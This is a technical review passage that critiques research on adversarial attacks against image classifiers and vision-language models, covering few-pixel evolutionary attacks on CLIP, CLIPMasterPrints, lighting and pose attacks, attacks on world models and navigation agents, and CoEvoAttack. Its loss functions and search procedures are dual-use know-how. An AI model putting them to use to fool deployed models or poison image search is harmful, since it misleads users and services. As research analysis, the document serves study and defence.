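In the untargeted attack, random 4 × 4 squares already fooled ALIGN on 85% of images, and evolved squares fooled it on 99%. This difference is very unlikely to be luck. The evolved squares failed on only one image, so they succeeded on at least 14 of the 15 images where random squares failed, and random squares did better on at most one. If the two methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand experiments.

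Even so, most of the success on ALIGN came from the choice of a square rather than from evolution. Botocan and colleagues report success only at the end of the search, so their figures do not show whether evolution would have fooled the first 85 images with fewer queries.

On the other models, a poor placement could cancel the benefit of evolution. On GroupViT, evolved rows did about two points worse than random scattered pixels. On ResNet-50 and VAN-base, the evolved rows, columns and diagonals stayed within about five points of the random attacks. Evolution helped most clearly on AltCLIP. It made a negligible difference there with 4 pixels, but with 16 even the worst evolved placement beat the best random one. The paper reports this gap as 0.7, presumably a misprint for 0.07, since no targeted attack on AltCLIP succeeded more than half the time.

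A stronger control would probably have narrowed these gaps. The random candidates draw their colour values from a normal distribution around mid-grey. If the program clips out-of-range values, about a third of all colour values end up at the minimum or maximum, and only about 3% of pixels have all three values at an extreme. Sparse-RS, the random search by Croce and colleagues, sets every colour value of an altered pixel to the minimum or maximum, on the reasoning that larger changes should fool the model sooner.

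Sparse-RS fooled the classifier VGG on every image by changing 150 pixels, using an average of 171 queries. Botocan and colleagues used only 16 pixels, so their results can't be compared with this figure. But Sparse-RS keeps changes that improve the attack without using a population, so running it on CLIP with 16 pixels and 30,000 queries would be a better control.

### Sampling error with 100 images

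If an attack succeeds on a share p of n randomly chosen images, the standard error of that share is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 images and a success rate of 50%, this is 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points in each direction. For several of the main results, Wilson's method, which also works for rates close to 100%, gives these intervals:

| Attack with 16 pixels | Success | 95% interval |
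|---|---|---|
| ALIGN, evolved square, untargeted | 99% | 95% to 100% |
| ALIGN, random square, untargeted | 85% | 77% to 91% |
| CLIP, scattered, targeted | 68% | 58% to 76% |
| CLIP, square, targeted | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| ResNet-50, scattered, targeted | 45% | 36% to 55% |
| VAN-base, scattered, targeted | 25% | 18% to 34% |

These intervals allow for the choice of images but not for differences between runs of the same search.

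Sampling error can't explain the 18-point advantage of scattered pixels on CLIP. The square's narrow lead on AltCLIP could easily be chance, and so could the order of the two placements on ALIGN at 4 pixels, where they differed by about one image.

Comparing results image by image would be more precise, because every placement on a given model used the same 100 images. Hu and colleagues did this when they compared freely chosen pixels with their X. Across 300 images and three runs of each attack, free pixels had an advantage of 11 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 14. The 2024 paper gives only overall success rates, so readers can't calculate such an interval from it.

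### Do scattered pixels work by disturbing more tiles?

Botocan and colleagues attribute the success of scattered-pixel attacks on vision transformers to the number of image tiles they alter. Sixteen random pixels fall in about 14 of CLIP-B/32's 49 tiles, while a 4 × 4 square touches 1.2 on average.

The results for the other shapes do not fit this explanation. A row of 16 pixels touches about 1.5 tiles on average and a diagonal about 1.9, so both should do more damage than a square. But on CLIP the square came second, followed by rows and columns, and then diagonals. Botocan and colleagues suggest that the square does well because it changes more of the information in a single tile. That may be true, but if scattered pixels can do well by reaching many tiles and squares by concentrating on one, almost any ranking could be explained.

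AltCLIP's results also count against the tile explanation. Its tiles are 14 pixels wide, so sixteen random pixels touch about 15.5 of them, while a square of sixteen pixels touches about 1.5. This difference is nearly as large as on CLIP, yet scattered pixels had no advantage on AltCLIP at this budget. ResNet-50 and VAN-base were also most vulnerable to scattered pixels, even though they have no tiles.

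A simpler explanation, which would apply to any kind of network, is that a free search can choose the most sensitive pixels anywhere in the picture, while a square can only cover adjacent pixels. *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde, 2021) provides some evidence for this. With white-box access and 300 images, the study compared 256 scattered pixels with one 16 × 16 block, choosing both by gradient size. Scattered pixels did more damage on seven of the eight networks. They left accuracy 6 to 26 points lower than the block did on the three convolutional networks, and 3 to 13 points lower on three of the four transformers. On the fourth transformer, the block did slightly more damage.

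*Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) also found that plain vision transformers withstood a white-box few-pixel attack better than the other networks it tested. This seems to count against the idea that tiles make a network especially sensitive to scattered pixels, although the experiment didn't compare pixel placements.

Tiles can still matter for other perturbations. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (2021) used gradients to build adversarial patches that exactly filled one 16 × 16 tile, then moved them. On the small transformer DeiT-tiny, the patches still fooled the model on about 29% of images when moved sideways by one tile, but on only 2.5% when moved by a single pixel. On ResNet-18, both rates were below 1%. A one-pixel shift barely changes the picture, so the difference on DeiT-tiny must come from the patch's alignment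 with the grid.

A similar experiment could test the explanation for scattered pixels. On CLIP-B/32, an attacker would evolve 16 pixels under three conditions:

- The pixels may go anywhere in the image.
- They must stay within one 32 × 32 tile, which the search chooses.
- They must stay within a 32 × 32 window that the search chooses from a grid shifted by half a tile in each direction, so that the window covers parts of four tiles.

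The two windows have the same area and give the search almost the same freedom. If the number of tiles matters, attacks in the shifted window should do more damage. If only the freedom to pick sensitive pixels matters, attacks in the two windows should do about the same damage, and both should do less than attacks that can place pixels anywhere. Repeating the test on ResNet-50, which has no tile grid, would show whether the shift has some other effect.

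### Does a square work by fitting a convolution kernel?

For ALIGN, Botocan and colleagues point to the image encoder's kernels, small filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels. They note that the success rate rose steeply when the square grew from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3 but only slightly when it grew to 4 × 4. They suggest that an attacker could use such a jump to infer the kernel size of an unknown model.

The evidence for a jump is weak. The targeted success rate rose from 57% to 71% and then to 74%, so the first increase was 11 points larger than the second. If the three rates came from independent samples, the standard error of that difference would also be about 11 points. Using the same images for all three sizes should reduce the error, but the paper doesn't report the results needed to calculate by how much. The first step also more than doubled the number of pixels, while the second added 78%, and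 success rates usually level off as they rise.

ResNet-50 is a counterexample in the same study, because most of its blocks have 3 × 3 kernels but scattered pixels worked better on it than squares. Botocan and colleagues also argue that an altered value would be disastrous for the max-pooling layers that follow, which pass on only the largest value in each small area. ResNet-50 has such a layer near its input, whereas EfficientNet shrinks the image by moving its kernels in larger steps.

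ALIGN's result also doesn't establish a particular vulnerability to squares, because the sparse attack could have chosen any of the squares that worked. Its search must have missed perturbations that the square search found, probably because it had to choose more numbers. Kernels might explain why so many squares fool ALIGN, but the difference between the two attacks also depends on how hard each search was.

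Experimenters could test the kernel explanation by training versions of the same network that differ only in kernel size and attacking each with squares from 2 × 2 to 7 × 7. If the explanation is right, the size at which larger squares stop improving the attack should change with kernel size. A similar test would work for VAN-base, whose robustness Botocan and colleagues attribute to dilated kernels, which leave gaps between the pixels they read. If this explanation is right, a grid of altered pixels with matching gaps should do more damage than a solid square.

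### Are multimodal models less robust?

Botocan and colleagues conclude that the two conventional classifiers are more robust than any of the multimodal models, but sampling error alone makes part of this uncertain. In the targeted 16-pixel attack, the success rate against CLIP was 23 percentage points higher than against ResNet-50, with a 95% interval of about 10 to 36 points. The rate against AltCLIP was only about 5 points higher than against ResNet-50, which could be chance, although the gap in the untargeted attack was wider, at roughly 15 points. VAN-base was clearly more robust than all four multimodal models.

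The cause of the differences is harder to identify, because the two groups differ in more than the use of text. The classifiers learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes from labelled examples, while the multimodal models learned from images and captions and had to match images to those classes without further training. Botocan and colleagues suggest this difference in training as the likely cause. The classifiers are also more accurate. A less accurate model may have got more of its test images right by a narrow margin, which a few pixels could overturn. The ranking by robustness roughly follows the ranking by accuracy. The main exception is GroupViT, which is the least accurate model but not the most vulnerable.

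ALIGN's input image is larger, so sixteen pixels are a smaller share of it, and an equal share would have been about 27 pixels. Input size therefore does not explain ALIGN's weakness.

Using only one caption per class may have put CLIP at a disadvantage. CLIP-B/32 classified 56% of images correctly with one caption, while Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024) measured 63% for the same model when they combined 80 captions per class in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. Averaging over many captions might also make the label harder to change, but neither study tested this.

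Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in one respect, by pairing CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers that have the same type of image encoder. They used several attacks, including the gradient-estimating NES with score access, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and 1,000 images. The accuracies before and after the NES attack were:

| Encoder | ImageNet classifier | Share of accuracy lost | CLIP | Share of accuracy lost |
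|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% → 57.9% | 24% | 59.9% → 30.5% | 49% |
| ResNet-101 | 76.2% → 57.5% | 25% | 62.3% → 36.2% | 42% |
| ViT-B/32 | 78.7% → 72.0% | 9% | 63.4% → 41.0% | 35% |
| ViT-B/16 | 84.2% → 75.5% | 10% | 66.9% → 42.8% | 36% |

CLIP lost a larger share of its accuracy with every encoder, so neither the encoder type nor CLIP's lower starting accuracy seems to explain the whole difference. The shares are approximate because the starting accuracies come from the full test set.

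The order was different for transfer attacks. After one of them, CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder classified 52.3% of images correctly, compared with 47.9% for the matching classifier, even though CLIP had started 16 points lower. This may be because perturbations built on an ordinary classifier transfer better to another ordinary classifier. CLIP therefore seems less robust to attackers who can query it directly, but not to every kind of attack.

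Even these matched pairs don't show whether the cause is learning from captions or the lack of training on ImageNet labels. Training CLIP's image encoder further on ImageNet and repeating the few-pixel attack would help distinguish the two. If the extra training made CLIP about as robust as ResNet-50, learning from captions would not be the cause.

The list of labels also affects success rates. Hu and colleagues' X-shaped attack fooled OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on 97.6% of 1,000 ImageNet images but only 62.1% of 1,000 COCO images. ImageNet has 1,000 labels, many of them similar, while COCO has 80. The images also differ, but a success rate measured with 1,000 labels may not predict the rate for a product that chooses among a few dozen.

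The other extension from 2026, *When Surfaces Lie*, kept the evolutionary search but replaced isolated pixels with wrinkle-like distortions. The attack lowered the accuracy of four CLIP-style models by 32 to 54 points on COCO images. This shows that evolutionary search can fool such models when its changes aren't limited to a few pixels, but it doesn't test the effect of placement.

### Altering the image after resizing

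Botocan and colleagues altered each image after resizing and cropping it for the model. This is sensible for comparing models, because differences in resizing and cropping cannot affect the results. They also argue that this setup resembles a real service that accepts images of a fixed size and publishes its preprocessing code. But someone who uploads a photograph to a website or chat assistant usually controls only the original file, and may not know how it is processed before it reaches the model.

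Suppose a service shrinks a 1024 × 1024 photograph to 224 × 224. Each pixel in the small image then corresponds to about 21 in the original. If the service averages them, changing one original pixel from black to white brightens the small pixel by only about 12 of the 255 levels. Attackers would have to change all 21 to give the small pixel any colour they like, so a 16-pixel attack would require changing more than 300 pixels. If the service instead keeps one pixel from each block and discards the rest, about 95% of the original pixels have no effect, and 16 changes are enough only if they are made to pixels that the service keeps.

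*Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini, 2022) measured how much preprocessing affects attacks that use only a model's output labels. It tested HopSkipJump against a ResNet-18 that received 1024 × 1024 images and shrank them to 224 × 224. The attack needed an average L2 distortion of 3.6 when applied directly to the model's resized input. When it altered the original image without accounting for the resizing, it needed 16.5 if the resizing kept single pixels and 25.5 if it blended neighbouring ones. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) likewise warns that leaving out a model's usual preprocessing can make it look more vulnerable than it is.

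An attacker can recover much of this loss. Sitawarin and colleagues also ran the attack at the model's input size, then calculated the smallest change to the original photograph that would produce the same small image after resizing. This reduced the distortion to 3.7 and 6.0. They could identify a common resizing method from the service's answers in about 49 queries on average, and an arbitrary one in about 630, both far fewer than the 30,000 queries that the few-pixel search may use on a single image. However, their attacks limited the overall size of the change, not the number of pixels, so nobody has yet measured how well a 16-pixel attack works on an uploaded file. Such an attacker would also need the model's scores, which a chat assistant normally does not give.

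## Searching latent codes and scene settings instead of pixels

The few-pixel attacks on CLIP search directly for pixel positions and colours. An attacker can instead evolve a list of numbers, which can be as short as six, and have a decoder, renderer or simulator turn it into an image for the attacked model to score. Every candidate is then an image that the program can produce. This restriction can exclude the best attacks, since a renderer that only turns and moves objects cannot add stray pixels to them.

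Philip Bontrager and colleagues introduced this approach as latent variable evolution in 2018. They used CMA-ES to search for image generator inputs that produced synthetic fingerprints, each matching many real ones. *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms* (2025) applies a similar search to image classifiers, on the argument that the meaning of the image doesn't guide pixel searches.

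### One image for many captions

In 2023, Freiberger and colleagues used latent variable evolution to look for a single image that CLIP would score above the true pictures for many captions. They call such images CLIPMasterPrints. If someone inserted one into an image database, it could rank first for many search terms and push down the pictures that users wanted.

Their main test used the titles and painters of ten famous artworks. For a set C of captions, the search minimizes

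$$L(x)=-\min_{c_k\in C}s(x,c_k)$$

where s is CLIP's cosine similarity. Only the worst caption counts. Suppose one candidate scores 0.40, 0.40 and 0.10 on three captions, and another scores 0.28 on all three. The first has the higher average, but it would lose the third caption to almost any suitable picture. The second would beat true pictures that score 0.27 on every caption, and this loss prefers it.

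Freiberger and colleagues search over latent codes, which are compressed versions of images, and turn them into full images with the decoder from Stable Diffusion. This image generator normally uses diffusion to produce a latent code and then decodes it, but they use only the decoder. For a 336 × 336 image, the latent code has 42 × 42 positions with four numbers each, or 7,056 variables, compared with 338,688 colour values. A full covariance matrix for CMA-ES therefore has about 50 million entries instead of about 115 billion.

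In each generation, CMA-ES draws about 31 lists of 7,056 numbers. The decoder turns each list into an image, CLIP compares the image with the ten titles, and the lowest similarity becomes the fitness. CMA-ES then updates its distribution. Over 18,000 generations, this comes to roughly 558,000 evaluations.

Freiberger and colleagues compared this search with two white-box methods that minimize the same loss. One is plain gradient descent from a random image, with no limit on the pixels. The other is PGD from a real image, with an epsilon of 15 brightness levels.

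| | What may change | Work | Similarity to the ten titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| True artworks | – | – | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Gradient descent | Every pixel, without limit | 1,000 gradient steps | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| PGD | Every pixel, by up to 15 levels | 1,000 gradient steps | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| CMA-ES | 7,056 latent variables | About 558,000 evaluations | 0.32 to 0.38 |

CMA-ES produced the weakest image, even though it used about 186 times as much CLIP computation as either gradient method, counting each gradient step as three forward passes. It also ran the decoder once for every candidate.

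### Why a weak result is enough, and what the decoder costs

A search engine ranks pictures separately for each caption, so a fooling image only has to score highest for its caption. For *The Scream*, the painting scores 0.27, the evolved image 0.33 and the gradient image 0.54. Both fooling images rank above the painting, so the gradient image's extra 0.21 is unnecessary. But the evolved image's margin is small for some titles. For *Las Meninas*, the evolved image and the painting both score 0.33 to two decimal places.

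The fooling images faced more competition in a test with 25 ImageNet classes. The gradient image outscored 99.92% of the validation pictures in those classes, the PGD image 99.76% and the evolved image 97.92%. The evolved image failed to outscore about 26 of the 1,250 pictures (50 per class). The evolutionary search had only 3,136 variables because the images were smaller, but it ran for 50,000 generations of about 28 candidates each, or about 1.4 million evaluations.

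The images also worked on captions not used in the search. On average across the other 975 ImageNet classes, the evolved image outscored 74% of the pictures, and the two gradient-based images outscored 87% and 89%. Much of this transfer is probably because many ImageNet classes are closely related, such as breeds of dog.

Blurring a 75 × 75 square anywhere in the fooling images lowered the similarity by about 0.1 to 0.2. The evolved image seemed less affected than the other two, but its score is only about 0.33, so even a small drop matters.

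Freiberger and colleagues suggest that the evolved image is weaker because the decoder restricts what it can look like and because CMA-ES has no gradients. Their experiment cannot separate these causes, but gradient descent on the 7,056 latent variables, with gradients backpropagated through the decoder, could. The decoder would be the obstacle if gradient descent also stopped near 0.33, and the search would be if it reached 0.5. A random search over the latent variables with the same number of evaluations would show how much CMA-ES contributes.

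This decoder also doesn't keep the images natural. It accepts lists of numbers that no photograph would produce, and the evolved images are grainy patterns that people can't recognize. The smaller space makes the search feasible without gradients, but 558,000 queries are still a lot to send to someone else's service.

### The gap between image and text embeddings

CLIP's training pulls matching images and captions together, yet their embeddings end up in two separate regions. The distance between these regions is called the modality gap, and it accompanies the low similarity, about 0.3, between photographs and even their best captions. Freiberger and colleagues suspected that an image unlike any photograph could have an embedding closer to the captions and so score higher than real pictures on many captions at once.

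In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) explain how the gap may form. Before training, the two encoders place images and texts in two tight clusters that are far apart. The training loss falls almost to zero as soon as each image is closer to its own caption than to any other, however far away that caption is. In their analysis, training first flattens each cluster along the line between them. It then matches images to captions in the remaining directions without changing the distance between the clusters. Others have attributed the gap to embeddings that vary in only a few dimensions, or to captions that omit most of what an image shows. Chowers and colleagues produced a gap in small simulations where the embeddings varied equally in every dimension, so the first condition isn't necessary.

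Some of the evidence fits Freiberger and colleagues' suspicion. Their PGD image still looks much like the photograph it came from, but the two image embeddings have a similarity of only 0.29. PGD also worked poorly when epsilon was 10 levels or less, which suggests the image has to move far from ordinary photographs. But moving towards text in general can't be the whole explanation, because the gradient image scored 0.54 or more on every title and only 0.24 on "Random noise image", a caption the search had not targeted.

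As a defence, they moved the two regions towards each other. Let Δ be the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. The shifted embeddings are

$$g'(x)=g(x)-\lambda\Delta,\qquad f'(c)=f(c)+\lambda\Delta$$

With λ = 0.25, the distance between the two averages halves. Freiberger and colleagues chose this value to preserve as much of CLIP's accuracy as possible. The table gives the share of real pictures that each fooling image outscored:

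| Method | Image made for the original CLIP, tested on it | Same image, tested on the shifted CLIP | New image made for the shifted CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 99.92% | 3.20% | 63.20% |
| PGD | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |
| CMA-ES | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |

The proofs by Chowers and colleagues suggest why the old images fail. If real photographs all lie at about the same position along the gap, moving the captions along it changes every photograph's distance from them by the same amount and leaves the photographs' order intact. The distance to a fooling image at a different position changes by a different amount. If that image had an advantage from lying closer to the captions, it loses some of it when the captions move towards the photographs.

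The last column matters more for security, because an attacker can rerun the search after the shift. The new images are much weaker, but one that outscores 39% to 63% of the real pictures could still spoil many searches. The result also doesn't prove that the gap causes the weakness. Any change to the embeddings might spoil images tuned to the old ones, so moving the embeddings equally far in a random direction would have been a useful control. Chowers and colleagues found that closing the gap made CLIP-style models more stable without lowering their accuracy, but they tested random noise, rounding and rephrased text, not adversarial images. *GapAttack* (2026) offers a more direct way to study the question, because it measures an embedding's position along the line between the two averages and includes that position in a targeted attack's objective.

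Freiberger and colleagues tried two other defences. For one, they trained a separate classifier to recognize fooling images, and it was right on 99.01% of a test set in which half the images were fooling ones. All the fooling images came from PGD, so the test does not show whether the classifier would catch evolved ones. No attacker tried to evade the classifier either. A real database would also contain far fewer fooling images. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of genuine pictures, it would flag 10,000 in a collection of a million.

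The other defence retrained CLIP to match noise and fooling images to a special label. CMA-ES ran one generation per training step to keep the fooling image up to date. Afterwards, the old fooling image scored poorly, but a new one, evolved from scratch, scored about as high as real pictures do on their own labels.

### Lighting and pose

A renderer can restrict a search more strictly than Stable Diffusion's decoder does, because each number describes something physical. In Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, each lamp has four numbers: two for its position, one for its brightness and one for its radius. A diffusion model relights the photograph, and CMA-ES looks for lamps that make CLIP misread it. To keep each setting within its permitted range, the attack computes it from an unrestricted number q:

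$$\text{setting}=A\tanh(q)+B$$

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, CMA-ES can draw any q without breaking the limits. The fitness function penalizes lamps that crowd together and images that look too different from the original. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) describes a related attack whose variables define a triangle of light that a projector could cast. The same kind of search can also help a model. *MAPS* (2026) uses CMA-ES with nine scene variables to find views of 3D objects that a classifier recognizes.

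A test of object poses by Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, includes a random control. Its six variables are three rotation angles, two shifts and a size. A generative model reconstructs the object in 3D from one photograph, and another puts the turned object back into the scene. CMA-ES ran for 15 generations, which took about 17 minutes of graphics processor time per image. The accuracy of OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on 300 images was

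- 98.0% on the original photographs
- 62.6% on average over ten random poses per image
- 54.0% on average over ten poses drawn from the evolved distribution
- 18.0% on the pose at the centre of that distribution.

The fairest comparison is between the two averages, where evolution lowered accuracy by less than nine points. The central pose lowered it far more, but a fair control for that pose would be the worst of as many random poses as CMA-ES tried. Some of the random poses' effect may also come from flaws in the redrawn images, since neither baseline redraws the object in its original pose.

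In a transfer attack on GPT-4o, evolving the poses reduced accuracy by a similar amount beyond what random poses did. The model answered 75.4% of questions correctly on the original images, 56.3% on random poses and 50.7% on poses from the evolved distribution, which the attack had built with a CLIP encoder.

Ruan and colleagues tested whether the poses themselves cause errors by recreating them with 12 real objects and filming them. OpenCLIP was right on 51.3% of the filmed frames, compared with all of the ordinary photographs and none of the generated images. The poses therefore do cause errors, but at a lower rate than in the generated images.

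### Camera paths in world models

A visual world model turns one picture and a series of camera movements or actions into a video of what would follow. In *BadWorld*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2026) look for a perturbation of the starting picture that ruins the video whatever the user does next. These models form each frame by turning random noise into a clean image over a series of steps. The attack makes the predicted steps as small as possible, so noise remains in the video.

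Here PGD builds the perturbation, using white-box access, 300 gradient steps and an epsilon of 0.05. The evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, has the unusual role of searching for camera paths on which the current perturbation does the least damage. PGD then updates the perturbation on those paths. Each path has 24 variables, which give the camera's angle, forward movement and sideways movement in each of eight frames. Limits on each value and on its change between frames prevent sudden jumps. The paper does not give the population size or number of generations for CMA-ES.

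Shen and colleagues compared the full attack with random noise of matching strength and with PGD trained on random camera paths, using 100 images and the world model Astra. They measured two quality scores and the mismatch in the scene's geometry. A stronger attack lowers the quality scores and raises the mismatch.

| Starting picture | Aesthetic quality | Imaging quality | Geometric mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
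| Unaltered | 0.501 | 0.690 | 0.151 |
| Random noise | 0.490 | 0.680 | 0.150 |
| PGD with random paths | 0.405 | 0.513 | 0.264 |
| PGD with evolved paths | 0.396 | 0.524 | 0.265 |

Almost all the damage comes from the gradients. The evolved paths slightly worsen one of the model's scores, slightly improve another and leave a third almost unchanged. Shen and colleagues also tested seven paths on each of the ten images that had best resisted PGD. On these images, the evolved paths lowered aesthetic quality from 0.440 to 0.425 and left imaging quality at 0.556. They report no success rate because they set no threshold for a ruined video.

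The gain may be small partly because the search scores each path with a single draw of random noise, and a path that looks difficult with one draw may be easy with another. The search also may not need evolution. Shen and colleagues chose CMA-ES because they consider gradients through the generation of a whole video impractical, but the fitness depends on only one prediction by the network, so computing gradients for the 24 camera settings might be feasible. Choosing the hardest of many random paths would be even simpler.

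### Noise in a navigation agent's view

*AdvNav* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attacks agents that follow spoken-style directions through scanned buildings. It adds the same noise to every image the agent sees, without changing the building itself. It uses Perlin noise, a smooth random texture that resembles fog or dust on a lens. A few parameters control each pattern, but the paper doesn't list them or give the value of epsilon.

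This attack uses a population of ten patterns. In each round, it tests each pattern separately by adding it to the noise built up so far and sending the agent along the route, then keeps the best addition. If none helps, the next round subtracts patterns instead. Crossover and mutation of the two best patterns produce new ones. With up to 20 rounds, attacking one instruction can take about 200 complete journeys, each with several queries.

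Whether the agent arrives is a poor fitness, because most changes to the noise make no difference to it. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore also add up, over all steps t, how close the agent comes to a wrong turn:

$$R=\sum_t\big(p_t^{\text{wrong}}-p_t^{\text{right}}\big)$$

Here p^right is the probability of the correct move, and p^wrong is the probability of the most likely wrong move. Once the agent leaves the route, the search instead uses the agent's final distance from the goal and the efficiency of its path. This method requires access to the model's scores and knowledge of the correct route, which someone attacking a robot in use would rarely have.

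The attack made HAMT, a transformer-based agent, fail on 49.70% of the instructions that it had completed without noise. A black patch over part of the view, with its position chosen by Bayesian search, managed 38.74%. Smaller tests on HAMT show which parts of the method matter:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Random search | 23.40% |
| Evolving patterns, no build-up of noise | 26.60% |
| Build-up from one fixed pattern | 38.30% |
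| Both | 47.87% |

These percentages fit 22, 25, 36 and 45 successes out of 94. The full method clearly beats random search, but building up the noise contributes more than evolving its pattern. The full method's advantage over gradient estimation (NES) is less certain, because the gap is seven instructions and could be chance. NES reached 39.33% with the same kind of noise, which fits 35 of 89 instructions. The full method reached 47.19%, or 42 of 89, in another test that also seems to have used 89 instructions.

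Attacks reportedly took 6.77 rounds on average, at about 32 seconds per round. Half of the attacks on HAMT failed, and if these had all run for 20 rounds, the average would have been above ten, so the reported figure may leave out the failures.

Success was higher against MapGPT, an agent that uses a large multimodal model to choose each move, reaching 65.96% with Qwen3-VL and 87.30% with GPT-4V. These tests began with only 165 instructions, and the percentages suggest that the methods were tested on different subsets. For GPT-4V, 87.30% fits 55 of 63 instructions, while the black patch's 27.40% fits 20 of 73. GPT-4V may have completed different routes each time it ran. If so, some failures under attack may be due to chance rather than the noise. An agent that failed 1% of journeys by chance would fail at least once in 200 journeys about 87% of the time. Repeating the journeys without noise,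 as often as the attack repeats them with it, would show how many of the successes the noise caused.

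## Evolving perturbations inside an object with the help of gradients

In *BadWorld*, PGD built the perturbation and the evolutionary algorithm only chose camera paths. CoEvoAttack, which Lin and colleagues presented in August 2026, applies both methods to the same pixels. It evolves nine perturbations of one object and takes a gradient step for each in every generation. The goal is to make a unified model such as Florence-2 mistake the object for something else, whichever task the user sets.

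Because the search uses gradients, the attacker still needs white-box access to the model on which they build the image. Evolving a population is worth the added computation only if it works better than using the same gradients alone.

### The CrossVLAD benchmark

Lin and colleagues tested their attack on CrossVLAD, a benchmark that Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *One Object, Multiple Lies*. It contains 3,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, each with one object to change and a target category for it. The changes cover 79 pairs of categories, such as cat to dog and bicycle to motorcycle. The object fills 10% to 50% of the picture and is the only one of its kind there, and at least three of the five human captions mention it. The picture contains nothing from the target category.

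Suppose the attacker wants a cat to become a dog. The four tasks count as successes under these conditions:

- **Captioning:** the caption mentions a dog and doesn't mention a cat.
- **Detection:** the model reports a dog whose box matches the cat's true box.
- **Region label:** the model receives the cat's box and answers "dog".
- **Location:** the model receives the word "dog" and returns a box that matches the cat's.

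Two boxes match if the area they share is more than 60% of the area they cover together. With S equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the main measure over N images is

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}S^{\,j}_{\text{caption}}\;S^{\,j}_{\text{detect}}\;S^{\,j}_{\text{label}}\;S^{\,j}_{\text{locate}}$$

A single failure makes an image's product zero. Zhao and colleagues also report the share of images on which at least three tasks succeed.

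Success on all four tasks is a much stricter measure than success on one. When Zhao and colleagues used PGD to make Florence-2 write a false caption, 93.5% of the captions were wrong in the intended way, but the attack succeeded on all four tasks for only 21.3% of images. Of the four single-task attacks, the one on region labels transferred best, succeeding on all four tasks for 42.0% of images.

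### CRAFT, the gradient baseline

Zhao and colleagues also designed an attack for this benchmark, called CRAFT. It finds the tiles that cover the object and takes their features F from the image encoder. PGD then moves these features towards the text embedding of the target category and away from the embeddings of all other categories, for 100 gradient steps at an epsilon of 16/255. The loss is

$$L=\max\big(0,\;s(F,E_{\text{other}})-s(F,E_{\text{target}})+0.9\big)$$

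where s is the cosine similarity. The loss reaches zero only when the target's similarity exceeds the others' by 0.9, so in practice the attack keeps pushing until the steps run out. The paper prints the update with a plus sign, which would raise this loss, but the method only makes sense if the attack lowers it.

CRAFT uses the object's box to select the features in its loss, but it can change pixels anywhere in the image. In the examples that Zhao and colleagues show, the perturbation is strongest around the object. On Florence-2, CRAFT succeeded on all four tasks for 47.1% of images. The rate was 45% when the boxes came from an object detector instead of human annotators, so an attacker doesn't need hand-drawn boxes.

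### The text population

CoEvoAttack starts with text. Let e_s be the embedding of the source category ("cat") and e_t that of the target ("dog"). The attack creates nine variants of e_s by adding random noise, and keeps every variant within a distance of 0.05 from it. A variant e has the fitness

$$\varphi_{\text{text}}(e)=-\Big(\big|s(e,z_0)-s(e_s,z_0)\big|+\|e-e_s\|_2+\beta\,s(e,e_t)\Big)$$

where z₀ is the average feature of the object in the unaltered picture. The first term penalizes a variant that fits the real cat better or worse than the original embedding does. The second penalizes distance from the original, and the third penalizes similarity to the target, with β as its weight.

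Selection, mutation and crossover improve the variants over 20 generations. Lin and colleagues call the resulting variants hard negatives, meaning examples close to the source category that the perturbed object should move away from.

The formulas for CoEvoAttack describe a text search followed by an image search, although the name suggests that the two populations adapt to each other. The text fitness depends only on the unaltered picture, and the nine embeddings stay fixed while the image search runs.

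### The image population

The image search starts with nine patterns of random noise inside the object's box. For a perturbation δ, let z(δ) be the average feature of the tiles in the box. The loss is

$$L(\delta)=1-s\big(z(\delta),e_t\big)+\frac{h}{9}\sum_{k=1}^{9}s\big(z(\delta),e_k\big)$$

and the fitness is −L. Lin and colleagues set h, the strength of the repulsion from the nine text embeddings e_k, to 0.2. If the object has a similarity of 0.20 to "dog" and an average of 0.30 to the nine variants of "cat", the loss is 1 − 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.86. If the two similarities change to 0.35 and 0.22, it falls to 0.694.

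Each generation has four steps:

1. The attack computes the loss and its gradient for all nine perturbations.
2. It divides each gradient by its average absolute value and adds it to a decaying sum of that perturbation's earlier gradients, known as momentum. Momentum keeps a perturbation on course when a single gradient points elsewhere.
3. It moves every colour value inside the box by a fixed amount against the sign of the momentum, then clips the result to epsilon.
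4. The genetic algorithm described earlier keeps the three perturbations with the highest fitness and fills the six free places with their offspring.

After 100 generations, the attack returns the perturbation with the highest fitness. Epsilon is 32/255. The gradient steps shrink from 8 brightness levels to 0.8, while mutation always adds noise of up to 3.2 levels. The description doesn't specify what momentum a child inherits, so anyone reproducing the attack has to choose it.

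Mutation probably contributes little, since random noise over so many colour values barely changes the loss compared with a gradient step. Selection is indirect, because the fitness compares embeddings and the attack never runs the four tasks during the search. The perturbation with the highest fitness may therefore not fool the most tasks.

### Results on three models

Lin and colleagues report higher success than CRAFT on all three models they tested. Their figures for CRAFT, however, are well below those that Zhao and colleagues had published. The table gives the share of images on which all four tasks succeeded:

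| Model | CoEvoAttack | CRAFT, from Lin and colleagues | CRAFT, from Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence-2 | 44.3% | 35.5% | 47.1% |
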